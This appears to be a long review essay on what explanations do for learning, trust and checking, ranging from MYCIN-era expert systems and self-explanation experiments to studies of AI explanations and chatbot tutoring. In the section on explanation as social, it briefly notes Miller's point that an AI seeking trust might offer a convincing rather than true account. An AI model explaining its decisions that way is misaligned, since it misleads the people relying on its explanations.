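# What explanation does for learning, trust and checking, and what this requires of explainable AI

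## What an explanation is and three things people use it for

An explanation is an answer to a why-question or a how-question, for someone who wants to use it. People explain things to teach, to account for their decisions, and to let others check their conclusions. Philosophers have written about explanation since Aristotle, and psychologists have studied it experimentally for decades. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have tried to build programs that explain their own output. This field is now called explainable AI, or XAI, and covers methods meant to make the outputs or workings of AI systems understandable to people.

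Suppose a bank refuses a woman's loan application, and three people ask why. A trainee in the lending department wants to learn the job, so he needs an explanation he can apply to other applications. The applicant wants to know whether the bank treated her fairly. An auditor wants to know whether the decision was correct, meaning that the figures were true and that the bank's lending policy, applied to those figures, leads to a refusal. Nobody can find out whether she would have repaid the loan, since she never received it. If a loan officer answers "her debts are too high for her income", the trainee has begun to learn how the bank decides and the applicant has a reason she can dispute, but the auditor can check almost nothing until he sees the figures. A fuller answer might satisfy all three people, but learning, trust and checking may also require different content, so that an explanation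 that is good for one fails another.

### Fact and foil

Philosophers call the thing that needs explaining the *explanandum*, here the refusal, and what explains it the *explanans*, here the debts. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science because he thought most designers of explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He considered only everyday explanations of why a particular thing happened, and found that they are contrastive, selective and social.

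Explanations are contrastive. People usually ask why an event happened instead of something else, typically the thing they expected. Miller calls the event that occurred the fact and the missing alternative the foil. His example is why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave it closed. It is a poor answer for someone who wonders why she did not turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action. A useful answer has to cite a difference between the fact and the foil. This also makes the answer shorter. If a program that sorts pictures of small animals labels one a spider and a user asks why it did not choose beetle, the program can cite the eight legs and leave out eyes, wings and stingers. If the foil were an octopus, the number of legs would not explain the choice, because an octopus has eight limbs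 too.

The applicant's question can have several foils, and each calls for a different answer. She may be asking why the bank refused her when it could have approved her, why it refused her and approved her neighbour, or why it refused her this year after approving her last year. Most of the writers Miller surveyed hold that every why-question has a foil, even if the speaker leaves it out. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber argue instead that some questions, perhaps including the trainee's, come from plain curiosity about how a fact fits into the world and call for an unbroken chain of causes. It is therefore safer to say that why-questions are usually contrastive than that they always are.

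Any event has far more causes than people want to hear about, so an explanation selects among them. Lombrozo, in *The structure and function of explanations*, gives the example of a forest fire. People cite the lightning and leave out the oxygen, though the fire needed both, and they ignore irrelevant details such as the day of the week. On her account, an explanation places the case under a general pattern (lightning can start fires), and the pattern determines which features are relevant. Explanations are useful to learners because the pattern also applies to new cases. Lombrozo warns that people draw the pattern from what they already believe, and an explanation based on a false belief helps to sustain that belief. According to Miller, a statistical generalisation such as "applicants like you often default" also tends not to satisfy people unless it comes with a cause.

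Finally, explaining is social. The explainer fits the answer to what she thinks the listener already knows, and the listener can ask another question. The two may also want different things. Miller observes that if a machine's explanation is meant to win a person's trust, a less likely but more convincing account might work better than the true cause. It therefore matters whose purpose an explanation serves, since the person asking presumably wanted to understand the decision.

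### What MYCIN could and could not explain

People often use the word "explanation" for three different things. A description reports what happened. A causal explanation states what caused it. A justification gives reasons intended to show that a decision was acceptable, though those reasons may have played no part in making it. If a loan officer refuses an applicant because he dislikes her and later cites her debts, the debts might justify the refusal without explaining it.

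Designers of expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, encountered this distinction early. The best-known expert system is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating infections. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. The chapter *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that a command displayed the current rule in LISP, a programming language, and that the team realised the same rule in English would give a physician a "partial justification" for the program's question.

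Clancey shows how this worked in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. When MYCIN asked whether a patient was a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences), the physician could type WHY. The program then displayed the rule that needed the answer, a rule about whether the patient was immunosuppressed. A second WHY displayed the goal behind that rule, which was to find out whether the patient had received steroids. A third displayed a rule linking steroids, in a patient with bacterial meningitis, to *E. coli* and two other organisms, with a number for the strength of the evidence. These explanations correctly described what the program was doing.

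MYCIN contained no account of why its rules were right. One rule barred the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight because the drug binds in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could give the right advice without containing that reason. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalled that when he joined the project in 1975, he knew what every word of the tetracycline rule meant but could not see why it was correct. Many of the physicians could not say why the rules they followed were right, or could do so only slowly and tentatively.

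The gap became a practical problem when Clancey built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. Students needed the reasons behind the rules, if only to help them remember the rules. They also needed to learn in what order to consider the possibilities, but MYCIN tried its rules in the order in which the programmers had entered them, so the true reason for considering one hypothesis before another was often just a rule number. Teachers had long told medical students to think of "bacteria eating glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but Clancey still thought it a useful mnemonic. These are a designer's observations about one system and its subject matter, not experimental results, but they are the earliest clear sign that a true explanation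 can be useless to a student and a false one can help.

Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, reached a similar conclusion with a different program. The Digitalis Advisor recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. It could print a trace of its steps, such as setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 because a patient's calcium was high. Some of the steps were only record-keeping, more likely to confuse a physician than to help. The trace also left out the reason for lowering the dose, which is that calcium and digitalis both make dangerous heart rhythms more likely. Swartout compared the program to a cook who bakes a good cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder.

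In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a figure, which it could answer. Others asked why a step was reasonable, such as temporarily cutting the dose (the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug). Others were unsure what a term meant, such as whether "stable" kidney function includes function that is abnormal but steady. The trials were informal, and Swartout did not analyse them statistically. To answer the why-questions, he built a system called XPLAIN, in which an automatic programmer wrote the advisor from a store of medical facts and principles and recorded how each step followed from a goal. XPLAIN took its justifications from this record of the program's design, because a trace of the program's run did not contain them.

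Researchers came to speak of the "recap as explanation" myth, the belief that replaying a program's steps explains its advice. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, trace the history and cite a ranking of 15 abilities that a medical system should have. The ability to explain decisions to physicians ranked first, and never making a wrong diagnosis ranked fourteenth. Mueller and colleagues also list practical reasons why MYCIN stayed out of the clinic, besides its poor explanations: staff had to enter the data by hand, the wards had no terminals, and a consultation took 20 minutes. They also warn that a justification can mislead. Telling users that the country's best physicians supplied a system's knowledge may persuade them to rely on it, but doesn't teach them where it goes wrong.

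### Why purpose comes first

The same printout can help a programmer and fail a student, so whether it explains anything cannot depend on the printout alone. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) argue more generally in *Metrics for Explainable AI* that whether a statement is an explanation depends on what a person needs, what she already knows and above all what she is trying to do. They list ten questions that users ask AI systems, among them "How does it work?", "What will it do next?" and "Why didn't it do z?", and link nearly every one to a different goal. They also distinguish how good an explanation is, which an outside judge can assess from a checklist, from how satisfying it is, meaning how well users feel they understand. Their model assumes that good and satisfying explanations help people understand the system better, and so make better decisions about when to rely on it. They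 call this a hypothesis, and it needs testing because a person can feel that she understands and be wrong.

One worry is that if explanation is relative to the listener, anything that pleases the listener will count as an explanation. The traditional view in the philosophy of science rules this out by requiring an explanation's content to be true. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that nobody can meet this requirement for opaque machine-learning models. He proposes aiming for understanding instead, which simplified and partly false models can support, much as idealisations do in science. The glucose story suggests that such models can help learners. They are harder to accept for the auditor, whose job is to catch convenient falsehoods, or for the applicant if the falsehood hides why the bank turned her down. How true an explanation must be,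 and about what, seems to depend on what people will use it for.

In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman argues, with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun, that anyone who proposes a method of explanation should name the task it improves and say how people are expected to use it. Part of their argument is that many methods compute the explanation from the inputs and the machine's prediction, so an ideal reasoner who already had both would learn nothing new about the world from it. Real people can still gain, because an explanation may help them notice something in the inputs that they would have missed. How much they gain depends on the task and on what they could already work out alone, neither of which can be determined from the explanation.

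The purposes of explanation can be divided in ways other than learning, trust and checking. Mueller and colleagues report one older scheme of verification, duplication and ratification, and others that add the clarification of concepts. The simpler division is useful because it is based on what the person does next. The trainee goes on to decide new cases, the applicant accepts or contests the decision, and the auditor approves the answer or sends it back.

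### What machines offer as explanations

Most present-day systems learn from data and contain no rules written by experts, so they often have nothing like MYCIN's rules to show as an explanation. Researchers have developed several substitutes. A feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it affected the output. A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision, so it includes a foil. A rule gives conditions under which the system reaches a certain output. An explanation by example presents similar cases or cases that shaped the system's response to this one. A reasoning trace is the text that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes while working toward an answer.

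An explanation may be faithful, checkable, both or neither. A faithful explanation correctly describes how the system reached its output. A checkable explanation lets the reader establish whether the answer is correct with less work than solving the problem from scratch. The rules MYCIN displayed were faithful, but a physician could not tell from them whether the diagnosis was right. A line drawn through a maze is checkable because anyone can follow it to the exit, even if the person who drew it guessed. Hullman notes that much research on explainable AI focuses on guaranteeing faithfulness, which may or may not help anyone use the explanation.

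The auditor could confirm the loan refusal in a few minutes from a note that sets out the applicant's income and debts, the relevant clause of the lending policy and the arithmetic connecting them, even if the bank's model reached the refusal another way. An applicant who suspects that the model marked her down for her postcode could not find out from that note whether she is right.

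## How explaining helps people learn

The trainee at the bank could learn by asking a colleague why she refused an application. He could also take home a stack of past decisions and try to explain each one to himself. Psychologists call explaining material to oneself while studying it self-explanation. They have found in dozens of experiments that people learn this way, though it is less obvious how this teaches them than how a colleague's answer does. Lombrozo's *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* describes it as "learning by thinking", because a person can gain real insight from it without making any new observation.

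*Explanation and Abductive Inference* (Lombrozo, 2012) separates explanation as a product, the finished answer, from explanation as a process, the attempt to produce one, which may fail. A teacher can give a learner the product, but the process takes place in the learner's head, and it may help her even if her explanation is poor.

### Students who explained their textbooks to themselves

The effect got its name from a small 1989 study of physics students, *Self-Explanations*, by Chi, Bassok and colleagues. The paper starts from a common fault of textbooks, whose worked examples show the steps of a solution but seldom the reasons for them. In one example, a block hangs from three knotted strings. The solution treats the knot as "the body" on which the forces act but doesn't give the reason, which is that three forces meet at the knot and must cancel out because it is at rest.

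Eight students who had not taken physics at university spent between 8 and 29 hours on the textbook over several weeks. Once they could correctly answer questions about the laws of motion, they studied three worked examples while talking aloud. They then attempted 19 problems, on which the four most successful students averaged 82% and the other four averaged 46%. While studying each example, the successful students had made about 16 statements that explained some of the physics, compared with about 4 for the others. Nearly all of the successful students' explanations justified a step, for instance by giving its purpose or the conditions under which it applies, and about a third drew on Newton's laws. A third of the other students' explanations only put the diagram into words.

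Both groups had stated Newton's laws about equally well before seeing the examples and talked about equally much while solving problems, so the successful students were not simply better prepared on the laws or more talkative. But they also spent almost twice as long on each example, and all the students chose how much to explain. Perhaps abler or keener students explain more and also solve more problems, without the explaining causing the success.

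Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, tested this with eighth-grade pupils, aged about 13. Fourteen pupils read 101 sentences about blood circulation and explained each one aloud. At 22 places in the text, the experimenter also asked them what some part of the system was for. Ten other pupils read the same passage twice. Test scores rose by 32 percentage points in the first group and 22 in the second. On the harder questions, which required knowledge that the passage did not state, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points.

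The pupils' spoken explanations partly solve the puzzle. Like the physics examples, the passage had many gaps, and it gave the function of only half of the 22 parts it described. One pupil read that the septum divides the heart lengthwise and that each side pumps blood to a different place, and concluded that the septum is like a wall that keeps the blood from getting "mixed up". This idea is in neither sentence. The pupil got it by combining the passage with everyday knowledge of walls. Explaining can therefore bring in information that is new to the topic but that the learner already had in another form.

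The pupils who explained did better even though, as Lombrozo points out, their explanations were often wrong. Chi's group suggested that a learner who states a mistaken assumption can then inspect and correct it.

The experiment has one serious weakness. The researchers had the second group read twice so that both groups would study for about as long, but the explainers took 2 hours and 5 minutes on average and the readers only 1 hour and 6 minutes.

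### How large the benefit is

Many researchers have since repeated the comparison with other subjects and age groups. *Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020), a doctoral thesis, includes a meta-analysis that Bisra and her colleagues first published in 2018. It combines 69 comparisons between learners who were prompted to self-explain and learners who were not, taken from 64 research reports with 5,917 learners. On average, the prompted groups scored 0.55 standard deviations higher (Hedges' *g*, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.65), where a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prompted learner did better than about 71% of those who were not prompted.

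This average conceals a good deal of variation. Bisra found that the benefit depended on what the other group was doing, and possibly on how long each group studied:

| Comparisons included | Average effect (*g*) | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 69 |
| Other group received no further explanation | 0.67 | 41 |
| Other group received a written or spoken explanation | 0.35 | 6 |
| Other group used another study technique | 0.30 | 7 |
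| Self-explainers took longer | 0.72 | 16 |
| Both groups took equally long | 0.41 | 5 |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, and 47 of the 69 comparisons did not report usable study times. Still, some of the headline figure probably reflects extra study time. Bisra describes an experiment in which McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson gave one group of schoolchildren extra mathematics problems while another group spent the same time explaining. The two groups did about equally well. Self-explanation looks like a good use of study time, but students may learn nearly as much by spending that time on practice.

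The type of prompt matters too. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), which summarizes the meta-analysis for teachers, reports an average effect of 0.87 for prompts to define or elaborate a concept and 0.42 for prompts to justify one's own decision. Prompts to comment on one's planning or performance averaged 0.19, and their true effect might be zero, perhaps because learners can answer them without thinking about the subject. School level and subject made no reliable difference. Six comparisons from East Asia averaged 1.91, more than three times the figure for North America or Europe, which is a reason not to assume that 0.55 applies to learners everywhere.

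In her earlier review, Lombrozo wrote that self-explanation helps most reliably with transfer, meaning problems that go beyond the material studied. The meta-analysis gives this little support, with an average effect of 0.53 for transfer and 0.50 for recall. But this comparison is a weak test because the two averages come from different studies with different materials. For mathematics, there is much less evidence that the gains last or occur in ordinary classrooms than that they appear on immediate tests.

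### Why explaining directs people to patterns

Filling gaps from prior knowledge cannot fully account for how explaining helps people learn, because explaining also helps with material they know nothing about. Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, proposed a further mechanism. An explanation places a case under a general pattern, as in the forest fire example, and they added that an explanation is better if its pattern covers more of the facts. Someone who tries to explain a set of observations, unlike someone who only describes or memorises them, therefore has to look for a pattern behind them and has a reason to be dissatisfied with one that leaves some of them out.

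To test this, Williams and Lombrozo invented two kinds of alien robot, glorps and drents, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants studied four of each. Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so body shape was an easy rule that worked for 75% of the robots. A second rule worked for all eight. Each robot's feet had a different shape, but the glorps' feet were all pointy and the drents' feet were all flat. To find this rule, a participant had to stop thinking of the feet as triangles or L-shapes and notice what they had in common.

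In the first experiment, 75 people spent 50 seconds per robot explaining why it might be a glorp or a drent, and 75 others spent the same time describing each robot. Afterwards, 26 of the explainers reported the rule about feet, compared with 6 of the describers. Body shape was the basis used by 40 describers and 14 explainers. The describers mentioned feet more often than the explainers did, so paying attention to the right feature was evidently not enough to find the rule. They named the particular shapes of the feet, whereas explainers more often used general terms such as "pointy".

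In a later memory test, however, the describers were better than the explainers at telling the robots they had studied from similar new ones, at least for the robots that fitted the body-shape rule. This difference did not appear among people who had found the better rule, so it was not caused by explainers finding that rule and then ignoring the details. Describing something seems to help people remember its details better than explaining it does. A student who has to memorise the bones of the hand may be better off describing them than asking why each one is there.

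Explainers might also have done better only because describing kept the other group from finding the rule. In the second experiment, Williams and Lombrozo therefore had the control group think aloud instead, and they told all 240 participants in advance that they would have to classify new robots. Each person explained or thought aloud about only two robots, which were either typical or exceptions to the body-shape rule. Of the 120 explainers, 48 found the rule about feet, compared with 16 of the 120 who thought aloud. Among those who thought aloud and answered a question about exceptions to the body-shape rule, about two thirds had noticed them, but few went on to look for a better rule. In the third experiment, the control group studied all eight robots for two minutes in any way they liked, and 8 of 60 found the rule about feet, compared with 17 of 60 explainers.

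The effect was consistent across three different control groups. In the last experiment, the explainers were no more likely than the others to think that a single feature separated the two kinds, so the instruction to explain had not simply revealed the answer. Explaining raised the chance of finding the rule from about one in ten to somewhat more than one in three, but most of the explainers in each experiment still did not find it.

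### When the pattern misleads

A learner who searches for broad patterns will sometimes find one that isn't there. Williams and Lombrozo expected explaining to do harm when the subject has no real regularities or the learner has seen too few cases, and they offered conspiracy theories as a possible everyday example. In 2013 they and Bob Rehder reported such harm in two category-learning experiments, one with artificial materials and one with descriptions of people. When the obvious pattern had exceptions, participants who explained learned the categories less well than those who did not, because they held on to the pattern and neglected the exceptions.

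If the first five refusals a trainee studies all happen to involve self-employed applicants, he could easily conclude, wrongly, that the bank refuses the self-employed. Explaining the refusals may leave him more convinced of this than only reading them would.

Explaining could have this effect by bringing broad hypotheses to mind, or by making people judge such hypotheses too favourably once they have thought of them. *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning* (Brockbank and Walker, 2022) tested these possibilities separately. In the first experiment, 86 students saw eight fishing lures, each made of two stacked shapes, and learned which ones caught fish. Half explained each result and half described the lure. The hidden rule was that a lure catches fish if its bottom shape is pointy. With the lures out of sight, the students wrote down the best rule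 they had found and classified new lures. Then, with the results visible again, they rated six possible rules on a scale from 1 to 7.

In this experiment and a second one, explaining helped people come up with broad and abstract rules, but it did not change how they rated rules the researchers gave them. The hidden rule had no exceptions, so the experiments do not show how explainers would rate a tempting but false rule. Still, they give no evidence that explaining makes people better at judging hypotheses. A learner who finds a rule by explaining still needs to test it on cases that might contradict it.

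### How people overrate their understanding

Explaining how something works helps people judge how well they understand it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and sewing machines. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices work, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell. Many had believed they understood the mechanism until they had to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil named this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. They found it was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, such as the capitals of countries, or for procedures, such as how to bake a cake.

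One likely reason is that people rarely need to know the whole mechanism. They can use a toilet knowing only that the handle makes it flush, and they can easily mistake that for knowing how the water gets out. As Lombrozo notes, everyday explanations usually rest on incomplete background knowledge. People often don't notice the gaps until someone asks about them.

Chi and colleagues found in 1989 that successful physics students judged accurately whether they had understood a step, and that these judgments guided their explanations. Weaker students were poor at noticing their own confusion, so they had less reason to stop and work on it. A person listening to a fluent explanation may also miss their own confusion, because following each sentence is much easier than producing the next one.

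### Producing an explanation and receiving one

Producing an explanation seems to help people learn more than being given one. Early studies could not show this because, as the research centre LearnLab notes in its account of a study by Robert Hausmann, they compared self-explanation with no explanation at all, so the learners who explained had both the activity and the extra content. The benefit could have come from the content alone. Hausmann's study compared self-explanations with ready-made ones, and in its preliminary results the students who produced their own did better. The meta-analysis includes six comparisons of this kind, with an average advantage of 0.35 for self-explanation. This is about half of its advantage over no explanation, which suggests that a supplied explanation provides a good part of the benefit but not all of it.

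Studies of classrooms and of young children also support this, but not conclusively. Chi and colleagues cite Noreen Webb's review of 19 studies in which pupils learned mathematics or computer science in small groups. Pupils who gave detailed explanations tended to achieve more, while receiving them made little difference. This is only a correlation, and more able pupils presumably do more of the explaining. Lombrozo describes an experiment in which Amsterlaw and Wellman gave children, mostly three-year-olds, 24 problems about characters with false beliefs, such as a bear who looks for an object that someone moved while he slept. All of the children learned the right answers. Those who had to explain every answer did better afterwards than those who explained half, and only they could solve a new type of problem, but they also had more sessions.

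Offering both kinds of explanation can reduce learning. Schworm and Renkl found in 2006 that students who received only prompts to self-explain learned more than students who received the prompts and could also call up a finished explanation. They thought the second group had put less effort into their own explanations.

Teachers still have reason to explain, because learners can construct explanations only from what they already know, and a beginner may not know enough. Williams and Lombrozo suggest that people who lack the knowledge to find the underlying regularities may at first do better with direct instruction or even plain memorisation, which may also give them the knowledge to construct explanations later.

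### What a teaching explanation has to contain

A ready-made explanation can also change how people generalise if it states what the result depends on. Lombrozo reports an experiment by Bob Rehder with imaginary "Kehoe ants". Participants learned that one ant had a certain property and judged whether another ant would have it too. Without an explanation, they relied on the ants' overall similarity. When Rehder told them which feature caused the property, they looked for that feature, and overall similarity hardly mattered.

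The loan officer's explanation that "her debts are too high for her income" helps the trainee in a similar way, because he learns from it to compare two figures and ignore the applicant's job and address. It would be more useful to him if it included the general rule, for example that the bank refuses anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of income. He also needs to know when the rule doesn't apply, such as when a relative guarantees the loan. Otherwise he is likely to apply it to every file, and if he keeps explaining refusals to himself, he may become more confident in it than he should.

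Someone learning a rule about lending will remember it more easily, and see when it makes sense, if they can connect it with something they already understand, such as what happens to a household that has little left after its monthly repayments. According to the studies that Lombrozo reviewed, explanations are less effective when they do not relate new material to what the learner already believes.

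Finally, the officer should leave the trainee something to work out, though it is less certain how much help she should give him. In an online experiment with 126 adults, Bisra found that general prompts to explain a passage led to better short answers than prompts about particular content or no prompts. Across the studies in her meta-analysis, general prompts also did somewhat better than specific ones, but the difference could be due to chance. If general prompts do work better, it may be because they let each learner focus on what he has not understood. The officer could hand the trainee the next application with the decision covered up, ask him what the bank should do and why, and show him her reasons only after he has given his.

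## What people learn from a machine's explanations

The trainee at the bank may one day get his explanations from the bank's model instead of a colleague. He could learn from them to judge applications without help, or to predict which applications the model will refuse. Someone can have either skill without the other. An experienced loan officer may have no idea what the model will do with an unusual file, while a clerk who has watched it for a year may predict its refusals without knowing whether they make sense. To foresee the model's mistakes, the trainee needs to know something about both lending and the model.

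Researchers test whether people have learned the subject by taking the machine away and measuring how well they do alone. To test whether people have learned how the machine behaves, researchers ask them to predict its decisions on new cases, which is called forward simulation. How well people do while the machine is helping is a poor measure of either kind of knowledge, because they can get the right answers by copying.

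### Choosing an explanation for a particular learner

A teacher who knows what a pupil already believes can pick the example most likely to correct it. Bayesian teaching is a mathematical version of this idea, which Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose as a common framework for explainable AI. The explainer favours explanations that are likely to lead a modelled learner to the target belief:

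$$P_T(x \mid \Theta) = \frac{P_L(\Theta \mid x)\,P(x)}{\sum_{x' \in \Omega} P_L(\Theta \mid x')\,P(x')}$$

Here Θ is the target belief, x is an explanation, such as an example or a heatmap, and Ω is the set of available explanations. P_L(Θ | x) is the learner model, the probability that the learner will hold the target belief after seeing x. P(x) is the weight the teacher gives to x before considering the learner, which might be higher for simpler explanations. P_T(x | Θ) is the probability that the teacher chooses x. The sum in the denominator makes these probabilities add up to one, so a teacher who wants the single best explanation can ignore it and choose the x with the largest numerator.

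Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of income. The trainee knows that there is a limit and thinks 30%, 40% and 50% equally likely. The explainer can show him one of three pairs of past decisions and has no prior preference among them:

| Pair of decisions | Limits that fit | P_L(40% limit given the pair) | P_T (chance of choosing the pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
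| Approved at 20%, refused at 60% | 30%, 40%, 50% | 1/3 | 2/11, or 18% |
| Approved at 35%, refused at 60% | 40%, 50% | 1/2 | 3/11, or 27% |
| Approved at 35%, refused at 45% | 40% | 1 | 6/11, or 55% |

If the learner model is accurate, the last pair is the best choice because it rules out both wrong limits. But suppose the applicant refused at 45% was self-employed and none of the others were. A trainee who suspects that the model simply refuses the self-employed could then explain the last pair by either the correct limit or self-employment. If he thinks all four rules are equally likely, the probability in the last row falls to 1/2, no better than for the second pair. An explainer unaware of his suspicion would still choose the last pair.

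According to Yang and colleagues, every method of explaining AI contains a learner model, though often only implicitly. RISE, which makes heatmaps for image classifiers, uses the classifier as the learner. It hides parts of the picture at random and highlights the parts the classifier needs to give the same label. LIME, a method of feature attribution, fits a simple linear model to the machine's behaviour around one case and presents its weights. SHAP, a related method, also uses a linear model, in which the scores of the inputs add up to the output. People are neither image classifiers nor linear models, so only experiments can show whether they learn from these explanations. Yang and colleagues' framework also treats the learner as passive, but in the experiments on learning a subject, much seems to depend on what the learner does.

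### When an explanation comes with the answer

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two pictured meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants answered three questions on each of eight facts. The first measured what they already knew, the second came with some form of help or feedback, and the third measured what they had learned. The researchers randomly assigned the facts to different forms of help so they could compare each person's results across those forms.

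Two forms of help involved no AI and were the same in all three experiments. For some facts, participants found out only whether their answer was right, and for others they also read an explanation after answering. The third came from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant and varied between experiments. In the first, 251 people saw its recommendation and explanation before choosing a meal. In the second, 268 people chose first, then saw both and could change their answer. In the third, 221 people saw only the explanation and had to work out for themselves which meal it supported.

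The scores below show how much of the possible improvement people achieved. Someone who goes from 50% right to 65% scores 0.3, because she has gained 15 of the 50 points available.

| What the Meal Assistant provided | Gain with its help | Gain afterwards, alone | Gain afterwards from right-or-wrong feedback | Gain afterwards from feedback plus explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
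| Both, after the person's own choice | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

The Meal Assistant improved people's decisions in every experiment, but they learned from it only when it gave no recommendation. When it gave one, they learned no more than from right-or-wrong feedback. People learned well from the same wording when it came as feedback on their answers, so the explanations themselves were not the problem. Gajos and Mamykina think people who had a recommendation could act on it without thinking about the explanation. People who read only that avocados are a significant source of fat had to find the avocado and draw the conclusion themselves, which is close to self-explanation.

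The second experiment's result is harder to explain, because those participants had already thought about the question. They may have simply accepted or rejected the recommended answer, or they may have paid less attention to an optional suggestion than to feedback on their own answer.

The third result held up when the researchers repeated the experiment with at least 270 new people. The comparison between experiments is less secure, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the experiments. The screens also differed, with green arrows pointing to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended answer in the first two. The Meal Assistant was always right and the whole study took about six minutes, so the results can't show how wrong explanations affect people or whether the knowledge lasts. People who enjoy demanding thought gained more from the explanation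 alone (0.388) than people who enjoy it less (0.255).

These explanations were all facts about food, and none described how the Meal Assistant worked. This supports an argument by Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023), in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, that explaining a system's algorithm may not be necessary if the aim is for people to learn. A heatmap over the avocado might have shown more faithfully how an image classifier worked, but a person who did not know that avocados are fatty could have looked at it and still not known.

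### Explanations that address a likely mistake

People can learn from an explanation that comes with a recommendation if it is the right kind. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, was an inactive 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle, become more flexible and exercise indoors in a group. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI suggested Pilates. The ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of Pilates. The contrastive explanation compared the two exercises: resistance training may build more muscle, but Pilates does more for flexibility.

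The researchers trained a model to predict the likely mistake, using choices that other people had made without help. In Bayesian teaching terms, this is a crude learner model because it assumes that everyone makes the same mistakes.

The researchers analysed results from 628 people. Each did five tasks alone, 14 under one of five randomly assigned conditions and then another five alone. The AI was right about 71% of the time. On the final tasks, adjusted for how well people had done at the start, the shares of correct answers were:

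- 0.47 after explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with the predicted mistake
- 0.43 after explanations that contrasted it with the person's own earlier choice
- 0.41 after explanations that contrasted it with a randomly chosen exercise
- 0.39 after ordinary explanations
- 0.32 with no AI

The difference between 0.47 and 0.39 was statistically significant, but the difference between ordinary explanations and no AI was not. It is less clear that the benefit came from predicting the mistake. The difference in learning between contrasts with the predicted mistake and contrasts with a random alternative could be due to chance, and people learned no more when the explanation addressed the choice they had actually made, which should have been the ideal contrast. Perhaps comparing any two options makes people think about how they differ. Buçinca and colleagues also found no correlation between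 how competent people felt and how much they had learned. Contrastive explanations did not make people less likely to follow the AI's wrong suggestions during the 14 tasks.

### Practising with a chatbot

A chatbot can explain a solution or just give it, and the user usually decides which to ask for. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied how this affects mathematics practice among nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. The researchers randomly assigned pupils to three groups. One practised with only their notes and textbook, another also had GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the third had a version of GPT-4 with safeguards, which gave hints and withheld solutions.

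According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), pupils with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam that they all took unaided. Pupils with the hint version did 127% better in practice and not detectably worse in the exam. Because the researchers assigned the tools at random, they can attribute the harm to unrestricted access and most of its disappearance to the safeguards. But even the hint version's large gain in practice did not carry over to the exam. Bastani and colleagues explain the harm by saying that pupils used GPT-4 as a "crutch", but the experiment did not control how pupils chose to use it.

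*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar loss of learning among 52 software developers. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar Python library for running several operations at once. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors. The AI group scored 17% lower (0.74 standard deviations) and did not finish significantly faster. Some of them spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

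The researchers also watched recordings of every participant's screen and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Developers who asked about concepts or had the assistant explain its code averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz, depending on the pattern. Those who left more of the writing or debugging to the assistant averaged between 24% and 39%. The developers chose how to use the assistant, so these scores don't establish that asking for explanations protects learning. The more curious or able developers may have asked more questions and would perhaps have done well anyway. The groups were also tiny, with about 26 people spread over the six patterns.

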